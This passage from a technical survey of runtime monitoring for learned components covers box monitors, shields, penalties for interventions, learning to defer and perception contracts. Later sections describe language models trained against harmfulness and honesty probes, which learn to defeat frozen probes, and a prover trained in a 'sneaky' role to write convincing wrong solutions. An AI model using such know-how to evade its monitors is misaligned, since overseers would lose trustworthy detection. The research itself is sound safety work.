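Other monitors use the values inside the network. They rely on the assumption, which Henzinger and colleagues state explicitly, that in layers near the output, inputs produce similar values if they belong to the same class and different values if they don't. A box monitor records the range of those values for each class.

1. Run the finished network on its training images and record the values in one layer, keeping only the images that the network classifies correctly.
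2. For each class, divide the recorded values into clusters, so that one large box does not enclose a lot of empty space.
3. Draw the smallest box around each cluster by recording the lowest and highest value of every neuron.
4. In operation, take the class that the network predicts and check whether the current values lie inside one of that class's boxes. If they don't, raise an alarm.

In Henzinger and colleagues' small example, the layer has two neurons. Training inputs of one class produce values from 0 to 0.04 in the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 in the second. Inputs of the other class produce values from 0.30 to 0.52 and from 0.45 to 0.51. Each class's two ranges form a box. If a new input produces 0.20 and 0.40, it is outside both boxes, and the monitor raises an alarm whichever class the network predicts. If it produces 0.02 and 0.30, the monitor accepts a prediction of the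 first class but not of the second. For a layer with d neurons, the monitor stores 2d numbers per box and makes at most 2d comparisons to check it.

The monitor never rejects an image used to build it, but it cannot detect an error whose values fall inside a box of the predicted class. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) adds a measure of how well the boxes fit the recorded values. It also uses the network's incorrect classifications, so the monitor has information about known errors as well as normal behaviour.

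An activation-pattern monitor is coarser, recording only whether each neuron is on (above zero) or off. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) store the patterns of all correctly classified training images for each class. The monitor accepts a prediction if the current pattern differs in at most γ neurons from one stored for the predicted class. A larger γ reduces alarms but lets more errors through.

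Their network for handwritten digits was wrong on 1.19 per cent of the test images:

| Permitted difference γ | Images that set off an alarm | Alarms that were justified | Share of the errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

The last column follows from the others. Reducing the monitor's warnings to a usable level removes most of its coverage, because many of this network's errors produce nearly the same patterns as correct answers. No setting of γ can change that overlap, so the network would need different features.

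Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, reduced false alarms in a different way. For each training image, he calculated how far each neuron's value could move under any disturbance up to a size Δ, and enlarged the recorded ranges to match. An input that differs from a training image by no more than Δ then cannot set off an alarm. On a laboratory race track, this cut false alarms from 0.62 to 0.125 per cent of images, while the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice about as often as before. At ten images a second, 0.125 per cent is still 45 false alarms an hour. Some other monitors in the experiment had no false alarms but gave few warnings of any kind. Cheng proposed further study of how to train networks that are easier to monitor.

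No one seems to have published such training for box or activation-pattern monitors by December 2026, although these monitors have been used in proofs about networks. The nearest evidence that it might work is Rubi and Katz's finding that the decision to abstain improved when it could influence the network's features. But they trained that decision to predict errors directly, which is easier to reward than a good fit to a box.

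### Keeping distance visible in the features

Ordinary training tends to make a network discard information that does not help distinguish the known classes. If a single feature such as height separates pedestrians from cars, the network may ignore everything else, and a horse can end up with the same internal values as a car. A box monitor then cannot tell the two apart. Engineers can shape the features in two ways to prevent this.

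One is to make each class compact:

loss = classification loss + μ × ‖z(x) − m_y‖²

The vector z(x) contains the internal values for the input x, m_y is the average vector of its class y, and the double bars denote the distance between them. The weight μ sets how strongly training pulls each class together. Compact classes fit into smaller boxes, which leaves more space outside for unfamiliar inputs. But the network may also pull unfamiliar inputs into the same small region, an effect similar to the feature compression that Krumpl and colleagues found.

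The other way is to limit how much the network may shrink or stretch distances. For any two inputs x and x′, the features should satisfy

k₁ × d(x, x′) ≤ ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖ ≤ k₂ × d(x, x′)

where d is a distance between inputs and k₁ and k₂ are positive constants. The lower limit stops the network from giving very different inputs the same features, and the upper limit stops small disturbances from changing the features too much. Engineers can enforce both in a network whose layers each add a correction to their input. If the correction stretches distances by a factor of at most s, with s below 1, the whole layer multiplies distances by between 1 − s and 1 + s. With s = 0.1 and ten layers, distances shrink to no less than 35 per cent and grow to no more than 259 per cent. This works only in layers that keep the number of values the same, and many image networks reduce it repeatedly.

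The usefulness of the guarantee also depends on how well the distance d captures the differences that matter. For camera images, the simplest choice is the difference in pixel values. This distance is large between two photos of the same street taken one step apart, but small between two photos that differ only by the presence of a small child. Limits on stretching can also prevent a network from learning sharp distinctions it needs, so accuracy may fall as s gets smaller.

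Feature shaping requires no outliers for training, but a team still has to choose μ, s and the layer to monitor. If it chooses the values that detect fog best, the result depends on fog, as it would with outlier training. The team should therefore choose the settings with some kinds of outlier and evaluate them with others, as in the test for outlier training. It should train one network with the added term and one without it, build the same box monitor for both, and compare the errors that remain at the same acceptance rate. Repeating the training several times shows whether a difference exceeds the variation between runs. A gain with a box monitor is not evidence of a gain with a lidar monitor, because the network's internal values are irrelevant to a lidar monitor.

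### Specialising where the fallback is weak

With the methods so far, abstaining costs the same on every input. In traffic it does not. Stopping in an empty side street is almost harmless, while stopping on a motorway may cause a collision, and a human driver who takes over may see well by day and badly at night. The loss of Cortes and colleagues allows for this if the constant c becomes a function c(x), although most of their analysis keeps it constant. If c(x) is the expected harm from the fallback in situation x, the objective becomes

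loss = harm from the component's error, if the component acts
loss = c(x), if the component hands over

Researchers call this learning to defer, especially when the fallback is a human whose recorded decisions are used to estimate c(x). Suppose an error by the component causes a harm of 1 and has a 5 per cent chance of happening, so the expected harm of continuing is 0.05. The component should hand over in the side street if c(x) is 0.01 there, but continue on the motorway if c(x) is 0.3 there.

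The objective also changes what the component learns. Once the component defers in some kind of situation, its own errors there no longer add to the loss, so training can use the network's limited capacity on other situations. Suppose a test has 500 daytime and 500 nighttime situations, and the human makes 10 errors by day and 100 at night. In both pairs, the component hands over to the human by day and acts at night.

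| | Errors by day | Errors at night | Component alone | Component with human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary component | 20 | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Component trained to defer | 70 | 30 | 100 | 40 |

The specialised component makes 25 per cent more errors on its own, but the pair makes 43 per cent fewer. A team that selected components by accuracy alone would reject the specialised one. The acceptance rate is 50 per cent in both pairs, so the improvement does not come from asking the human more often.

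Specialisation can increase errors if the human performs worse than the training data suggested. If a distracted driver makes 80 errors by day, the specialised component and driver together make 110. Without the handover, the specialised component makes 100, whereas the ordinary component would make only 80. Drivers who rely on an automated system may well pay less attention than those whose decisions the team recorded, and they need time to take over. The estimate of c(x) should therefore come from people using the system and include late reactions.

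Outliers matter here too, because c(x) is estimated from recorded situations. In an unfamiliar situation, the component may keep control because it has wrongly learned that the human would do worse. Tests should use drivers and situations that were not in the training data, and should also measure the component when the fallback is slow or unavailable. If the system must remain safe then, the requirement for the pair must also limit the component's errors when it acts alone, which may rule out the specialisation that made the pair better.

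## Using the monitor's signal to train the component

Each alert from a monitor marks a situation in which the component may be unsafe, so engineers can collect alerts as training data without paying people to label them. But a component trained on alerts may learn to avoid triggering them without becoming safer, or may come to rely on the monitor to intervene. To detect these problems, engineers need to measure safety by more than the number of alerts and run some tests with the monitor off.

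Even successful training can lower the monitor's coverage, a possibility that Terrosi and colleagues raised but did not resolve. In the earlier example with 80 easy hazards and 20 hard ones, the monitor raises 76 alerts for easy hazards and only 2 for hard ones. Training on these alerts would mainly remove hazards that the monitor already catches, because the alerts contain almost no information about the hard hazards, which cause most of the accidents.

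### Why an override alone teaches nothing

Many controllers are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Suppose a car approaches a stationary lorry, and the agent can either brake or carry on. If it brakes, it loses one point for the lost time. If it chooses to carry on, the monitor overrides it and brakes just as hard, and the agent also loses one point.

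| Agent's choice | Reward with override only | Reward with override and penalty | Reward without monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Carry on | −1 | −1.5 | −100 (crash) |

If the agent carries on with probability p, its expected reward is

- with the override only: −(1 − p) − p = −1
- with the override and a penalty of 0.5: −(1 − p) − 1.5p = −1 − 0.5p
- without the monitor: −(1 − p) − 100p = −1 − 99p

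With only the override, the reward is the same for every p, so it doesn't train the component to change p. With the penalty, a lower p gives a higher reward, as it would without the monitor.

Small differences between the agent's braking and the monitor's can make things worse. If the car loses 1 point when the agent brakes but only 0.8 when the monitor brakes later, the agent learns to keep driving until the monitor brakes. The penalty for triggering the monitor must then exceed 0.2 points to make braking the better choice for the agent.

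Some training methods record the action the car carried out instead of the one the agent proposed. The record is then "brake, −1" whether the agent proposed braking or the monitor overrode it, so the agent learns nothing about carrying on towards a lorry. It may judge carrying on by its experience on clear roads, where there is no penalty, and keep proposing it when a lorry is ahead.

### Shields during training

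Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute the monitor, which they call a shield, before training starts. They write the safety requirement as a logical formula, add a coarse model of the environment, and treat operation as a game in which the environment picks the next observation and the controller picks the next action. The shield permits an action only if the controller can still avoid violating the requirement afterwards, whatever the environment does.

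One example is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Its valve lets in up to two litres a second and, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. Opening it can therefore add six litres before it can close, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. With replacement, engineers have to decide what reward the agent gets for the unsafe choice. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two options, a punishment and the ordinary reward. A punishment teaches the agent that the action is unsafe, but doesn't guarantee that the agent will never choose it again. With the ordinary reward, the agent's final policy may well include unsafe choices. The shield must therefore stay active after training in either case.

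Relying permanently on a shield is acceptable if the shield is always available and its model is correct. In a simple driving simulation, a shielded agent that was not punished learned faster than an unshielded one and never hit a wall, while the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training. Punishment can also reduce performance. In one maze-like world, the only agent to find the best route was not punished and could offer the shield three actions ranked by preference.

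The shield's main weakness is its model, as the shield with an outdated vehicle mass showed. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) replace exact transition probabilities with sets of possible ones and require a minimum probability of safety in the worst case. They prove that their shield permits every policy that meets this requirement and no others. Engineers can estimate the sets from samples, but the guarantee then holds only with a stated confidence.

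### Switching the monitor off after training

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested how agents behave once the monitor is removed. "Run-time assurance" is the aerospace term for a monitor with a fallback. The researchers trained 880 agents, ten for each of 88 set-ups, to balance a pendulum or dock a simulated spacecraft. In the docking task, the spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from its target and must come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. The monitor enforces a speed limit that is about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres and falls as the spacecraft approaches.

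The paper compares two kinds of monitor. A handover monitor switches to a backup controller at the last moment, as in the Simplex architecture. A filter makes the smallest change to the agent's command that safety requires. Each kind has one version that checks against a safe region defined in advance and another that simulates what the backup controller could still do. The results below are for spacecraft docking in two dimensions with PPO, a common training algorithm. The last column, calculated from the paper's step counts, is the share of time the spacecraft broke a speed limit.

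| Monitor in training | Penalty for interventions | Docked, monitor on | Docked, monitor off | Speeding, monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handover, defined region | No | 85% | 83% | 67% |
| Handover, defined region | Yes | 88% | 89% | 0.2% |
| Handover, simulated backup | No | 92% | 34% | 84% |
| Handover, simulated backup | Yes | 73% | 46% | 36% |
| Filter, defined region | No | 96% | 23% | 92% |
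| Filter, defined region | Yes | 93% | 80% | 39% |
| Filter, simulated backup | No | 96% | 19% | 93% |
| Filter, simulated backup | Yes | 95% | 77% | 43% |

Agents trained with a filter but no penalty docked almost every time with the monitor on, and about one time in five with it off. The success rate alone can also be misleading. In the first row, it hardly changes when the monitor is turned off, but the spacecraft then breaks the limit two-thirds of the time.

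The penalty reduced speeding with all four monitors but eliminated it almost completely with only one. A likely reason speeding persisted with the others is that the penalty was tiny. Agents lost 0.001 points for each step with an intervention and earned 1 point for a successful docking. The penalised agents trained with the filter and a defined region still needed about 200 interventions per run, which deducted only 0.2 points. Breaking the speed limit deducted at least 0.1 points a step. The agents with the handover monitor and defined region probably received this larger penalty too. When trained without the intervention penalty, they averaged −22.5 points with the monitor on, and only repeated speeding can produce such a low score. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

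Hamilton and colleagues also trained agents with the penalty for speeding but no monitor. When tested without a monitor, these agents docked in 68 to 93 per cent of runs and broke the limit in less than 0.2 per cent of steps. Hamilton and colleagues consider this the most effective method overall, but recommend a monitor with penalties where training itself must be safe, for instance on a real vehicle. The range from 68 to 93 per cent comes from four batches of agents that were, as described, trained in the same way. Differences of that size between monitors may therefore be due to chance, but a fall from 96 to 19 per cent is too large to explain that way.

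Dependence on the monitor also varied with the task. In three-dimensional docking, penalised agents trained with the handover monitor and simulated backup docked in 89 per cent of runs with the monitor on and 92 per cent with it off. None of the unpenalised PPO agents needed the monitor to balance the pendulum. A second algorithm, SAC, rarely docked at all, so its results are weak evidence about dependence.

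The worst method recorded the monitor's action as the agent's own. Agents trained this way with PPO almost never docked, even with the monitor on. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the monitor's corrections kept the agents from exploring alternatives.

An experiment must vary the override and the penalty separately to show which helps. *Learning When to Act* (2026) removed both at once from the training of three simulated controllers. Performance fell in all three tasks, but the comparison can't show how much of the drop came from removing the penalty.

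### Retraining after a takeover

In the classical Simplex architecture, the complex controller stays switched off after a takeover and learns nothing from it. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, retrain the controller while the fallback is in charge:

1. The neural controller proposes an action from which the fallback might not be able to recover. The monitor blocks the action and hands over to the fallback.
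2. The neural controller keeps proposing actions, which the vehicle does not carry out.
3. A simulation computes what each proposed action would have done in the next time step. An unrecoverable action gets a large penalty, and any other gets the ordinary reward.
4. The training algorithm updates the neural controller from these results.
5. The neural controller takes over again once the vehicle is well away from the region where the monitor would intervene.

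The main test used a small simulated rover that drives to a target between obstacles. Its top speed is 0.8 metres per second, and it can stop from that speed in 0.2 metres. At top speed, the monitor intervenes if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle, a distance that includes safety margins. The neural controller regains control when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The gap between the two distances prevents constant switching.

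An unrecoverable action cost 20,000 points and reaching the target earned 10,000, so the rover could not profit from being rescued. In 10,000 runs the fallback took over 456 times and stayed in control for 70,974 time steps, each of which produced one update. Phan and colleagues then tested the neural controller without the fallback from 1,000 starting points:

| Result | Before retraining | 20,000 updates | 50,000 updates | 71,000 updates |
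|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable action | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Target reached | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

Extending the original training by three million samples helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because retraining concentrated on places where the controller had failed. But the obstacles were the same in training and testing, so the table doesn't show how well the improvement carries over to new surroundings.

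A second test used a simulated artificial pancreas whose fallback stops the insulin pump. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Without the fallback, the controller reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards. But Phan and colleagues had deliberately undertrained the controller, so it had unusually large room for improvement.

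They also compared two ways of training a pendulum controller from scratch. One method replaced each unrecoverable action with the fallback's action and trained on the replacement. The other penalised the proposed action and ended the run safely. With two algorithms, the first method produced controllers that chose an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, usually within about 15 steps. Controllers from the second method never did so in 500 steps. The penalty is not the only difference between the methods, since only the second ends the run, but the result agrees with the docking experiment, where training on recorded corrections also failed.

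*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) describes a later version of the architecture that nevertheless retrains on the fallback's actions. This option is preferred because it needs no simulation and so takes less computation. Learning from the fallback's actions may be less risky in retraining than in training from scratch, because the method keeps the samples from the original training and replaces them only gradually. Testing the retrained controller without the fallback would show whether this reduces the risk enough.

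### Training a language model against probes

In these control experiments, the monitor applied a rule about speed, angle or distance. Many properties of a language model's answers have no such rule, so researchers train the monitor as well. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal values as it processes text and gives a score for a property such as harmfulness. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a September study from Zurich and Tübingen, used probes as the only signal for making models safer. Its training objective is

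loss = (1 ÷ N) × Σ max(0, 1 + z) + β × drift

Here z is a probe's score for one token (a word or part of a word), and the sum runs over all N tokens and all probes. A positive score indicates harmful text. A score of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum, a score of −0.4 adds 0.6, and a score of −1 or less adds nothing. The drift term measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of the original model on ordinary requests, and β sets its weight.

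For harmfulness, the study used Mistral 7B Instruct, which had never learned to refuse requests, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusals had been removed. For honesty, it used Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model. It trained the first harmfulness probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. In each of 50 training steps, the model answered eight harmful and eight harmless requests, the probes scored the answers, and the loss was used to update the model.

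The main comparison was between frozen probes and probes trained further after each step. With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, for every model and type of probe. The internal values for harmful and harmless text had shifted in the same direction, so both ended up on the harmless side of the probe's fixed boundary. Suppose harmful text originally scores 1 and harmless text −1. If training lowers both by 3, they score −2 and −4. The frozen probe then classifies both as harmless, although they are as far apart as before.

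The updated probes followed this shift, and harmfulness fell substantially. The study selected model versions that kept at least 95 per cent of their original performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. On Mistral, this training balanced safety and performance better than training on pairs of good and bad answers did, until the number of pairs reached 5,000.

At the selected stages, though, explicit refusals made up at most 1 per cent of the models' responses to harmful requests. When asked for instructions for a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" with chicken. Other responses looked helpful but contained nothing usable, and many, especially from Mistral, were broken text. The loss penalises internal signs of harm but does not specify a good answer.

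The honesty results were more coherent. The MASK test checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked plainly. Training against one updated linear probe per layer raised the share of honest answers from 47 to 63 per cent. Using several probes per layer raised it to 70 or 75 per cent, depending on their design, and preserved general performance. But the study also used the test's 100 questions to select the best versions, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated. With so few questions, the difference between 70 and 75 per cent could easily be chance.

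### What the study measured as monitorability

To test whether monitoring still worked after training, the study fitted new linear probes to each finished model. The table gives their AUROC on held-out text at each model's best layer.

| Training | Mistral, harmfulness | Llama, harmfulness | Qwen, dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 89% | 99% |
| Single updated probe | 87% | 90% | 98% |
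| Several updated non-linear probes | 85% | 87% | 99% |

Most changes were small, but there were exceptions. For Mistral trained with several probes, AUROC on the requests used in fine-tuning fell from 97 to 91 per cent. On MASK, where probes had worked poorly from the start, it fell from 73 to 72 per cent with one probe and to 69 with several. In a variant that refitted the probes from scratch after every step, harmfulness also became harder to detect in some later layers.

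These figures show that a team with labelled examples can build a working probe after training, but not that the old probe still works. New probes also scored between 85 and 90 per cent on models trained against frozen probes, and those models were still harmful, so a high AUROC is not evidence of good behaviour. The original model wrote the answers to the fine-tuning requests, so the test doesn't show what share of the trained model's own remaining harmful answers a new probe would catch. That share is the figure closest to monitor coverage.

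Researchers disagree about whether anyone should train against such probes. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in 2025 that developers should never train on signals from interpretability tools, because models may learn to defeat the tools that people need for auditing. Neel Nanda replied in 2026 that researching such training is reasonable. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* partly supports both sides. The frozen probes failed, as Mowshowitz would expect, but the updated ones improved behaviour without much loss of detectability. However, 50 training steps on fairly small models is mild pressure compared with the training of a leading model. Earlier work reviewed in the study found that such training can make models either honest or evasive, depending partly on how good the detector is and how closely training holds the model to its original behaviour.

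### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

A monitor can also help train a model to produce answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large language model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems for a much smaller model, the verifier, to check. In most of the reported experiments, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power.

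In each round of training, the verifier first learns to distinguish correct from incorrect solutions, using equal numbers of each from earlier rounds' provers. The prover then trains in two roles. In the helpful role it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that do. The next round's verifier starts afresh and also trains on these new deceptive solutions. The prover and the verifier never train on the same problems.

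As an independent test, Kirchner and colleagues gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover was trained only for correct answers, it became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable, and people judged them less reliably. When the prover was trained with the verifier, people judged its helpful solutions about as reliably as those of the original model. This prover became considerably more accurate than it was at the start, but remained less accurate than the one trained only for correctness. This loss, which the paper calls a "legibility tax", resembles the accuracy that a classifier can lose when engineers make its errors easier to detect.

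The results depended on the verifier's size. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and solutions were poor. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to follow, and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can predict the mistakes of a similar verifier too easily, but they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

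They also tried rewarding the prover only for the verifier's score, without checking whether its answers were correct. In each round they trained the prover until it got fewer than 20 per cent of its training problems right. Repeating this made the verifiers harder to deceive, but a pilot study with some design flaws found no significant improvement in how well people could judge the solutions.

The reward in the successful version depended on known correct answers, so the method only works for tasks where somebody can supply them. The probe study also needed labels, but it refitted its probes to the changed model's representations of the same labelled texts, whereas each new verifier was trained on the prover's latest mistakes. Applying the verifier approach to a car would mean collecting the retrained detector's new errors and adding them to the monitor's training data.

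### Choosing how to use the monitor in training

A frozen monitor can be a good training signal if the component can satisfy it only by being safe. The rover's monitor nearly meets this condition, because a rover that always keeps its braking distance won't hit a stationary obstacle as long as the sensors and brakes work as modelled. A learned monitor offers no such assurance, and the probe results are a strong reason to update it during training. After each update, though, the team must measure the monitor's coverage and false alarms again. Updating also requires labels from a source other than the monitor, such as simulated crashes or human judgement.

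Penalties matter most when the monitor is incomplete or can fail. Suppose a component creates 20 hazards over a certain distance and the monitor has 90 per cent coverage, so two accidents remain. If training with unpenalised overrides raises the number of hazards to 200, the same coverage leaves 20 accidents. A penalty must outweigh whatever the component gains from an override, including saved time. But it also punishes the component for false alarms, so a large penalty from an inaccurate monitor can teach a car to avoid safe manoeuvres. The team can reduce this problem by checking in simulation which overrides were necessary and penalising only those.

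The team should keep a second monitor out of training and use it only for evaluation. Suppose each monitor raises 100 alerts before training. If the first raises 5 afterwards and the held-out one raises 12, the component has probably become safer. If the held-out monitor still raises 80, the component has mostly learned to avoid triggering the first monitor. The comparison is informative only if the held-out monitor has different weaknesses, for example because it uses another sensor or was trained on different data.

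A held-out monitor also becomes a less reliable test each time the team uses it to choose between versions of the component. The version with the fewest alerts may be the safest, or it may be the one whose errors the monitor misses. The team therefore needs either separate monitors for choosing a version and for the final test, or a direct count of accidents. In a simulator, the team can switch off every monitor and count the accidents, which also shows whether the component has come to depend on the monitors' interventions.

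## Verifying the component under assumptions that the monitor checks

A proof can cover infinitely many situations, whereas counting accidents in a simulator covers only the situations simulated. For a learned component, however, a proof almost always depends on an assumption, such as that the images resemble the training data. In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers prove that the component behaves safely if a condition A holds, and the monitor checks A in operation. They must then show that the monitor detects violations in time and that the fallback works when it does, but they don't have to show that A always holds. Suppose A fails once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one violation in a hundred. Even if every missed violation ended in a crash, this would cause at most 10⁻⁵ accidents an hour. Engineers can calculate this bound without knowing how the component behaves when A fails.

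Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend writing a contract of this kind for each learned component. The assumptions may cover sensor quality, weather and delays, and the expected properties may cover output range and response time. They add that a proved property of a network is useful in practice only if engineers connect it to a requirement for the whole system.

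### A proof that starts inside the network

Today's perception networks are too large for a proof that starts from the camera image, and it is also unclear what to assume about that image. If every pixel may take any value, the proof has to cover pure noise. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) reports that verification then always produces counterexamples that experts reject as unrealistic.

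The proof therefore starts at a layer near the output. It assumes that the layer's activations, the values it computes, stay within the ranges recorded on the training images. A box monitor checks activations against these same ranges.

Suppose the layer has two activations, a and b. On the training images, a lies between 0 and 2 and b between 1 and 3. The rest of the network computes the steering angle in degrees as 3a − b. Within these ranges, the smallest angle is 3 × 0 − 3 = −3 and the largest is 3 × 2 − 1 = 5. If every angle between −6 and 6 is safe, this calculation proves that the output is safe for any image whose activations stay within these ranges. The monitor raises an alarm when a or b leaves its range.

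New images will sometimes produce values slightly outside the recorded ranges. To reduce false alarms, engineers can widen each range by a small buffer δ at both ends. The output then lies between −3 − 4δ and 5 + 4δ, so a larger buffer loosens the proven bounds. The alarm counts in the table are invented.

| Buffer δ | Range of a | Range of b | Output | Proof succeeds | False alarms in 10,000 images |
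|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 2 | 1 to 3 | −3 to 5 | Yes | 120 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 to 2.25 | 0.75 to 3.25 | −4 to 6 | Yes | 30 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 | −5 to 7 | No | 8 |

The proof allows a buffer of at most 0.25. At ten images a second, even that buffer leaves 108 false alarms an hour, and a designer who can't change the network has few options left.

Retraining the network can allow a larger buffer. Suppose the team penalises extreme activations during training, and on the same images a now lies between 0 and 1.5 and b between 1.5 and 3. The output then lies between −3 and 3, and the buffer can grow to 0.75 before the proof fails. But the penalty carries the same risks as other training for compact features, and the team has to record the ranges and repeat the proof after each retraining.

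A tighter description of the activations can help without retraining. The output reaches 5 only if a is 2 while b is 1, a combination that may never occur. If b − a was always between 0 and 2 on the training images, the monitor can check this difference too, and any input that passes its checks must give an output between −2 and 4. Cheng and colleagues found that a separate range for each neuron was often too coarse for a useful proof, so they also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons.

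### What the box leaves open

The proof limits the output but does not show that the output is right. Suppose the network produces a = 1 and b = 2 on a straight road and steers by 1 degree. If it misreads a sharp bend and produces the same two values, it steers by 1 degree again, and the car leaves the road even though the angle is within the proved limits and the monitor raises no alarm.

*Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) illustrates how replacing the box with several smaller ones excludes some unfamiliar images. Engineers can repeat the proof for each smaller box. But this doesn't help with the misread bend, because it produces the same activations as an ordinary road.

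A stronger proof would relate the output to the scene, for instance by showing that the network never steers far left when the road bends right. Nobody can define "the road bends right" in pixels, so Cheng and colleagues trained a small classifier that reads the same late layer and recognises right-hand bends. They then searched the box for activations that the classifier labels as a right-hand bend but that make the network steer far left. If there are none, the property holds for every image whose activations lie in the box and that the classifier labels correctly.

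They applied this to a network that Audi developed to compute the next point for a car to drive to and the direction it should face. The training data came from one section of the A9 motorway in Germany. They proved that the network never steers far left when the road bends right, but they couldn't prove that it never steers straight ahead on such a bend. They suspect that the network itself is the cause.

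The guarantee also assumes that the classifier recognises every right-hand bend. If 2 per cent of all images show a right-hand bend that the classifier misses, the guarantee covers only the other 98 per cent, and the box monitor does not detect the misses. For some properties, no usable classifier existed. When Cheng and colleagues tried to recognise vehicles in neighbouring lanes from the late layer, the classifier did hardly better than chance, probably because the network had discarded the information it needed. A team that knows in advance which properties it wants to prove could train the network to keep the relevant information.

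### Perception contracts

Another way to relate the output to the scene is to limit the error. A perception contract assigns to each true state of the vehicle a set of permitted observations. It has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in all the conditions covered, the perception component's output lies in the permitted set.
- Correctness: if the controller receives any permitted observation, the vehicle stays in a region from which it can remain safe.

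The braking car needs 13.8 metres to stop from 50 km/h and must start braking when the gap falls to 15.2 metres. Suppose the contract allows the detector's reported distance to be wrong by up to 2 metres. If the controller brakes when the reported distance falls to 17.2 metres, the true gap is at least 15.2 metres, and the car stops in time. If fog increases the error to 4 metres, the car may not brake until the gap is 13.2 metres, which is too late.

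The contract gives the detector's developers a target and the controller's developers a guarantee. A looser contract is easier for the detector to meet, but the car has to brake earlier. With an allowance of 4 metres, it would brake at 19.2 metres even on a clear day. A team that develops both parts can choose an allowance that suits both.

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that refines a contract using both test data and the safety requirement. For an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through a series of gates, the analysis identifies the states and surroundings in which the manoeuvre is safe, and can also find conditions that may make the manoeuvre unsafe, such as a low sun. A monitor could check for such conditions directly, for instance by calculating the sun's position from the time and the aircraft's heading.

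### Acting on the worst state that fits the observation

The monitor can't check conformance directly, because it would need the true state. But it can use the contract in reverse to calculate which true states fit an observation, as *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) had already done. If the braking car's detector reports 18 metres and the error is at most 2 metres, the true distance is between 16 and 20 metres.

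In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (September 2026), Miao, Darir and Mitra use this set to correct the perception instead of raising an alarm. Their method gives the controller the riskiest state in the set, which in this example is a distance of 16 metres. They prove that the vehicle stays safe if the controller is safe with perfect perception, the true state always lies in the set, and any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

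They tested the method in the CARLA simulator on a car that keeps its lane and follows another vehicle. One network detects the vehicle ahead and another finds the lane markings. Three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. With perfect perception the car was safe in all of them, but with the learned networks it was safe only in the nine with clear weather. The correction made the car safe in 33 of the other 45 scenarios and did no harm in the nine clear-weather ones. On average, the car took 2.8 per cent longer than with perfect perception.

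Miao and colleagues traced the 12 remaining failures to moments when the true state was outside the calculated set. They had estimated the set with a neural network trained on about 5,000 pairs of observations and true states, rather than deriving it from a proved contract. On new data, the set contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. At ten observations a second, the theorem's assumption would be violated almost once a second. Most of these violations are evidently harmless, but the theorem does not cover them. Nothing in the car detects them either, though a second distance sensor could detect some.

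Nine of the 12 failures occurred with one controller, three with another and none with the third, although all three used the same perception networks and correction. Some controllers may tolerate errors better, or may steer the car into fewer situations where the networks fail. Either way, the accuracy the networks need depends on the controller, so a contract written for one may not suit another.

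### Combining confidence in several assumptions

A proof about a whole vehicle usually depends on several assumptions, and a monitor can often only estimate whether each one holds. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, give the example of an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline and avoids obstacles. The proof always assumes that

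- the vehicle is in a state for which the verification succeeded
- it responds to commands as its model predicts
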